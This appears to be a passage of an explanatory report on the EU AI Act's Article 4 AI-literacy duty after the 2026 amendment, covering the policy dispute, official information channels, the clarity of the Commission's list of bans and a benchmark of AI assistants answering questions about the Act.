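The agency would still breach Article 4 if it gave employees the tool without any guidance. A video on an unrelated use of AI, such as self-driving cars, would probably not be enough either, because the measures must reflect what employees already know and how they will use the AI. The Act sets no EU-wide maximum fine for breaching Article 4, so any penalty would depend on national law. Consumer law still applies to claims about a balcony that does not exist.

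The amendment did not weaken the separate rule that employers must assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems. But that rule does not apply until December 2027. Before then, Article 4 is the Act's main training requirement for a recruiter who uses a ranking tool.

### The dispute over the change

The Commission originally wanted to go further and end companies' own legal duty to train their staff. In November 2025, it proposed instead that the Commission and the member states "shall encourage" companies to do so. It estimated that this would save businesses €222.75 million a year, according to the European Parliament's research service. That was more than half of the maximum savings it expected from all its changes to the AI Act.

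In recital 8 of the amendment, the European Union says that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and that it burdens smaller companies in particular. It adds that AI literacy should be a priority whether or not the law requires it.

The estimated saving is a weak argument for the final text, because it was calculated on the assumption that companies would no longer have a duty at all. Some of the saving could come from less paperwork, but the rest would have to come from less training, which is contrary to the aim of recital 8.

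Business groups wanted different things. Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025), which represent telecoms companies, supported the Commission's change. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, described even the old Article 4 as an "obligation of means", which required companies to take reasonable steps but not to achieve measurable results. The association reported that many companies had already added AI training to their existing procedures. It mainly asked for enforcement to be delayed until the high-risk rules apply. It also worried that "encouragement" from Brussels and national governments would produce a confusing mixture of guidance and codes that companies would feel obliged to follow.

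The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected to the Commission's proposal in January 2026. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they warned that mere encouragement would undermine the purpose of Article 4 and suggested requiring the Commission and regulators to publish guidance instead. In a press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) added that any new duty on public bodies should "complement, not replace" the companies' own duty.

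The European consumer organisation BEUC made a more practical objection in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It argued that the wording would affect enforcement, liability and consumers' chances of compensation, especially where a company uses an off-the-shelf system that none of its staff understand. BEUC also said the lack of enforcement cases was no reason to weaken the duty, because many authorities were still being set up. The Standing Committee of European Doctors also wanted to keep the duty.

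In *AI Omnibus* (April 2026), BEUC asked lawmakers to keep the original wording or at least adopt Parliament's version, which preserved a duty for companies. The final text is close to Parliament's version. It keeps a binding duty, as critics of the proposal wanted, but drops the level of knowledge against which an authority could have measured a company's efforts.

According to the European Parliament's research service, Parliament's committees also wanted the Commission and member states to support AI literacy "in society". The final Article 4 only requires them to support providers and deployers, particularly smaller ones.

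### What anyone owes the public

Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes a division of labour in which EU institutions focus on public awareness, national authorities support voluntary codes, and organisations train their staff. The legal duties are less evenly divided:

| Who | Task | For whom | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers | Chatbot notices, deepfake labels and other Article 50 disclosures | People who meet the system or its output | Yes |
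| Deployers of listed high-risk systems | Notices and explanations about decisions | The person concerned | Yes, but generally not until December 2027 |
| Providers and deployers | Support for AI literacy | Staff and others working for them | Yes |
| Commission | Practical examples of how to comply with Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Yes |
| Member states | Training and awareness-raising about the Act | Small companies, deployers and, where appropriate, local authorities | Yes |
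| AI Office | Information platform; campaigns about the Act's obligations | Operators; the campaigns' audience is not specified | Yes |
| AI Board | Recommendations with common objectives for AI literacy | Commission and member states | The Board must adopt them, but nobody has to follow them |
| AI Board | Help with public awareness of AI's risks and people's rights | General public | No |
| Companies | Voluntary codes that promote AI literacy | Whoever the code covers | No |

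The AI Office's duty to run campaigns is the closest the Act comes to a duty to inform the public. But it is in Article 62, which is about helping providers and deployers, and the campaigns are about "obligations" rather than rights. The AI Office could therefore fulfil this duty by advertising only in trade magazines.

Borrowers and chatbot users can learn about the rules from a notice when they need to know them, but a company that illegally scores its customers won't tell them it is doing so. General information about the Act therefore matters most for the prohibited practices.

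### The official channels

The main official source is the Single Information Platform, a website the AI Office launched in October 2025, according to RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk*. The duty to provide it took effect only in August 2026. Reed Smith's *Get your AI Act together* quotes the Act's description of the platform as offering easy-to-use information "for all operators across the Union". Operators are mainly the companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use AI, so the platform's legal purpose does not include helping a rejected job applicant.

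The Single Information Platform combines answers to common questions, a searchable copy of the Act and material from member states. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* describes the platform's compliance checker, which asks users about their AI system and shows which duties may apply. Users can send other questions to experts at the AI Act Service Desk. NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website, presents the desk as open to questions from everyone, but describes its tools as help for organisations.

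The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* was still a beta version in August 2026. On the Italian version of its page, the Commission apologised that the tool was available only in English. A small Italian company would therefore have to answer legal questions in a foreign language, as well as face the difficulties that staff had with a similar tool in the classification trial.

According to the European Commission's *Accessibility statement* (2025), the platform also failed the EU's standard for accessible websites when it was last tested by the Commission, on 30 September 2025. That was just before the launch, and the Commission may have fixed some of the problems since.

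The Commission's guidelines contain the most useful examples, but they are long and mainly help companies and authorities apply the law. National regulators publish shorter explanations. For example, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, clearly sets out the new bans and dates. However, its list of key changes leaves out the change to Article 4, one of the few that affect almost every company using AI.

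### Can a reader tell what is banned?

The European Commission's main page on the AI Act is meant for a wider audience than the compliance checker is, so it is a fair place to judge how plainly the Act is explained. Readers should be able to find out there whether a particular use is banned and where to complain about it.

The table compares what someone might reasonably conclude from the page's list of bans with the likely legal answer.

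| Use | Likely conclusion from the list | Likely answer under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre detects anger in employees' voices | Banned | Banned |
| Police search last week's station footage for a robber | Not banned, if the reader notices "real-time" | Not banned, but high-risk |
| A booking assistant falsely claims that only one room is left | Banned as "harmful manipulation" | Not banned, because the harm is too small |
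| A welfare office uses people's social media posts to decide whom to investigate | Unclear | Banned as social scoring |
| Someone puts a colleague in a bikini with AI | Banned | Probably not banned |

The page works for the first two cases but would mislead or confuse readers in the other three. These are judgements about the wording, and a test with real readers might give better or worse results. The list is adequate as an overview, but the European Commission leaves the conditions for its guidelines to explain, and few people will open those to check a single advertisement.

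The page also gives no complaint address next to the bans. At the top, it directs people with questions to the Single Information Platform. Where to complain depends on who supervises the system, which few complainants will know.

A more useful entry on social scoring could read:

> An organisation may not use AI to judge you over time by your behaviour or personal characteristics and then treat you worse, if the information comes from an unrelated part of your life or the treatment is out of proportion. For example, a welfare office may not investigate you because of what your friends post online. A lender may still check whether you pay your debts. If you think someone has broken this rule, you can report it with this form, and we will send your complaint to the right authority.

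Ten entries of this length would fill about two pages, far less than the guidelines. With the form, the authorities would have to agree on how to forward complaints, but complainants would no longer have to work out which authority supervises what.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people will ask a chatbot about the Act instead of reading an official page. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports how eight AI assistants answered 110 questions about the Act. Five were specialist assistants that companies and a university entered in a challenge. The other three were general systems, two of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

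Each question came with up to five points that a correct answer had to include. Another AI model checked the answers against these points, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 judgements they examined. In a harder version of the test, the question followed a long conversation. A simulated user then objected that the answer might contain made-up information, and only the assistant's second answer counted.

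| Assistant | Fully correct answers | Fully correct in the harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialist (Ansvar AI) | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Older general system with web search | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| Weakest specialist (anonymous) | 62.7% | 61.8% |

GPT-5.5 with web search therefore missed at least one required point in 12 of the 110 answers. That error rate is good enough for a first overview, but risky for a company deciding whether it can sell a product. Three of the five specialist assistants did worse than GPT-5.5 in the basic test, so buying one does not guarantee better answers.

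Users can tell little about an answer's accuracy from its style. Even the weakest specialist passed the test for professional and clear language in 97% of its answers. References are more helpful because users can look them up. GPT-5.5 with web search cited 99% of the expected articles and annexes, but it was less reliable at finding the exact paragraph.

Some answers marked wrong may have been right. Assistants most often failed the question of whether a system that only structures information for a listed high-risk use is itself high-risk. Virgolin and colleagues wanted a clear "no" and marked "not necessarily" as wrong. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer. Assistants also often listed "limited risk" as a category without explaining that the Act does not define it, a mistake that the Commission's own pyramid encourages.

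The results may also be too favourable, because an answer could include every required point, add a false claim and still pass.

The consultancy regenold ran and paid for the challenge, and all three researchers are affiliated with the company. It invited about 50 organisations, but only five took part, and it let those five hide their names after seeing their results. The test's questions and code are public, so others can check the work.

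The test is weaker evidence of how well the systems answer ordinary people's questions. Most of its questions were ones a compliance officer would ask, and the researchers told the general systems to answer as experts on the Act. Someone who describes an unfair loan refusal in their own words, without mentioning the Act, might get a worse answer or one about a different law.

The questions also covered the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the amendment, so the test does not show whether a chatbot would correctly tell a victim of a nudification app about the new ban, or a job applicant about the postponement of the high-risk rules.
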